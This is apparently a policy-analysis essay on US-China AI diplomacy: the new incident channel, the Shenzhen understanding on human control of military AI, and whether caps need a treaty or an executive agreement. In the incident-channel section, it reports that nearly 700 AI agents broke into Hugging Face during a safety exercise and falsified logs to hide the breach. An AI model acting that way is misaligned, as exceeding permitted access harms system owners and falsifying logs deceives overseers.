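A dispute over another issue can end an agreement that both sides still find useful. In the model, a crisis lowers c and p, because a government already under sanctions has less reputation and trade left to lose. If c fell from 5 to 1 and p from 1 to 0.5, the loss from leaving would drop from 17 points to 7. Leaving openly would then bring a net benefit even if the monthly gain were only 2.

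Negotiators have tried to protect a treaty from wartime withdrawals. Finke describes a clause in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons under which a member that gives notice of withdrawal while at war stays bound until the war ends. No state with nuclear weapons has signed that treaty. The United States and China would probably be just as unwilling to give up their right to leave an AI agreement during a war, and a government that wanted to leave badly enough could ignore such a clause.

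An informal separation of issues is easier, and the United States and China practised it to some extent in November. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), and the meeting went ahead. But this is weak evidence, since neither leader gave up much at the meeting. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the relationship between AI talks and chip controls among the issues the two governments still need to address. A confrontation over Taiwan would be a much harder test. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States had to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks in the relationship.

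Insulation also makes it harder to reward compliance. If Washington promised to keep chip policy separate from AI safety, it could not reward China with chips for complying. A narrower promise might combine insulation with rewards by tying a few named benefits only to compliance with the AI agreement. China would have reason to doubt such a promise, because Congress or a later president could still cut off the benefits over Taiwan or trade.

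### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the delegations were mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. The two countries then went more than two years without an official AI dialogue, as noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

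Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI, and added detail to the plan at their Washington summit in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but it was unclear which incidents it would cover or what each side would tell the other.

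In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the purpose was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The incident channel was still not working in mid-November. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, VOA reports.

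Before the channel can work well, each government has to learn about incidents at its own companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for alerting the other side. He suggested one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. If such agents broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American attack.

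Other experts would reserve the channel for worse events. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants alerts to reach both leaders quickly if an incident affects the systems that control nuclear weapons.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials, for their part, have expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. This is partly a question of legal authority, because the US government can't reliably report an incident to Beijing if American companies have no duty to disclose it to the government.

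The model has little relevance to the channel as long as the channel limits nothing, because neither country would gain much by leaving. That makes the channel easier to keep than a cap on training. But it is also much less useful for catching cheats, since each government reports on itself. Its main value would be avoiding false alarms, including those that could set off agreed retaliation. Even so, a government might stop reporting if it thought its rival was using the reports to find weaknesses. Triolo says the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

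### The understanding on human control of military AI

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is consistent with Bessent's version but much more general.

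Even Bessent described the understanding in two ways. He first said it covered "any military decisions", but in the same interview he also said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Under the second version, a drone could perhaps choose and attack a single vehicle without a person's approval. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. Neither has announced any monitoring.

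Monitoring would be very hard in any case, because satellites can show that an attack took place but not whether an officer or a computer ordered it. In the model, if a breach took two years to discover, a gain of 1 point a month would be enough to make it worthwhile (28 points against 17). The real loss might be even lower, because without an agreed text a government could deny any breach.

The understanding could also fail without either government deciding to abandon it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An officer who approved each recommendation within seconds would still technically be involved. The model does not cover this gradual change because it assumes a deliberate choice to break a commitment.

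Even without an agreement, both leaders may keep the decision to start a major war in human hands, since neither is likely to want a computer to make it. The temptation to delegate to AI is greater for smaller, faster decisions, which Bessent's narrower version may leave out. According to Liao, China's military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries.

The Lima statement of 2024 was easier to interpret because it concerned one decision, the use of nuclear weapons. The two governments could extend that approach by listing other decisions that a person must make, such as ordering an attack on the other side's early-warning satellites, and by publishing their own rules on who has to approve each decision. An outsider still couldn't confirm compliance, but a violation would be easier to define.

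On his return to Washington, Trump also said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or give a timetable, KJZZ reports. In Shenzhen that week, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. It is hard to tell whether he means binding limits.

### Treaty, executive agreement or pledge

The incident channel and the exchange of testing practices don't need a ratified treaty. Either government can start them under its existing powers and correct them as it learns. A cap on training large models is more likely to need a ratified treaty, because it would cost companies money and require inspectors to enter private data centres.

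| | Ratified treaty | Executive agreement | Non-binding pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | New START took 303 days from signing to entry into force | Can take effect on signature if existing law is enough | Can take effect in days |
| Power over American companies | Usually needs a separate law as well | Needs a law unless existing powers are enough | Existing powers only |
| Changing the limits | Needs new approval, unless the treaty lets officials revise them | Officials may be able to agree changes, within any limits set by Congress | The governments can change them at will |
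| Best use for AI | Long-term caps with intrusive inspections | First caps, declarations and trial inspections | Incident alerts, exchanges on testing, early promises of restraint |

An American president may be unable to agree to a militarily important cap by executive agreement alone. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the executive branch from obliging the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or under a further law passed by Congress. It is unclear whether a cap on training AI models would count as a limit on armaments. If it did, the president could still avoid the Senate's two-thirds requirement by getting both houses to approve the agreement as a law.

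### What ratification would add

Supporters of ratification want an AI agreement to outlast the president who signs it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a cap on AI would probably have to last longer than that. The Geneva channel shows how easily an informal arrangement can disappear when an administration changes. Ratification may offer some protection, but a law limiting the president's power to withdraw, like the untested one on NATO membership, would address the problem more directly.

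Inspectors, laboratories and an international staff would also need steady funding. Ratification might make that funding more secure, because senators who voted for a treaty might be more willing to pay for it. But it wouldn't guarantee the money, because the House of Representatives must also approve the spending and has no vote on ratification. The United States can also fund a treaty's organisation without ratifying the treaty, as it does with the test ban treaty.

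The argument from legal authority is stronger. Governments would need the power to make AI companies report their chips, admit foreign inspectors and stop a training run that exceeds the cap. A pledge between presidents does not give them that power, and a ratified treaty may not be enough either. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law governing inspections of American companies until October 1998. That law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and a similar power could undermine verification of an AI agreement.

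For this purpose, domestic law matters more than the form of the international agreement. Congress could pass one law that approves an executive agreement, gives the government the necessary powers and authorises the spending. Such a law would usually need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, seven fewer than a treaty needs if all 100 senators vote. It would also address part of China's concern about American regulation, because Beijing could read what the law required American companies to do.

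### The case against waiting

Waiting for ratification could leave the two countries without limits while the technology changes. If an AI treaty took as long as New START to enter into force, and training methods kept improving at the rate cited in the draft treaty, a fixed cap would by then allow a model that would have needed about two and a half times as much computation on the day of signing. Negotiators could allow for this by setting a lower cap or letting officials revise it. The Senate might object to letting officials change an important part of the treaty after senators had voted on it.

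The wait could also last far longer, as it has for the test ban treaty. If the Senate rejected an AI treaty, as it rejected that one in 1999, the result could be worse than a modest executive agreement. Other governments would have seen the United States refuse to be bound, and later presidents would hesitate to try again.

Delay does further harm if governments put off verification until a treaty is ready. Governments can already count chips, exchange lists of data centres and test inspection methods at sites whose owners agree. This work could shorten the detection time, d, before any cap takes effect. In the model, reducing d from four months to one prevents the secret breach, whereas doubling c does not. In the open exit, raising c would help, and so would rehearsing a response so that it takes three months instead of four.

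Starting with a weaker arrangement has risks too. A vague pledge can make governments look active and reduce the pressure for enforceable limits. If Beijing expects the next US president to drop the arrangement, it may avoid difficult concessions such as admitting inspectors. The United States would similarly doubt a Chinese promise that nobody could check. An early arrangement would be more useful if it included verification from the start and set a deadline for the two governments to decide whether to make it binding.

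The United States and China could begin with what Trump and Xi say they have already agreed. Bessent's account of human control, a definition of a major military operation and a list of the decisions that a person must make would fit on one page. The two countries could sign it as a pledge without a Senate vote. The Straits Times reported before the Shenzhen meeting that the two leaders were likely to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
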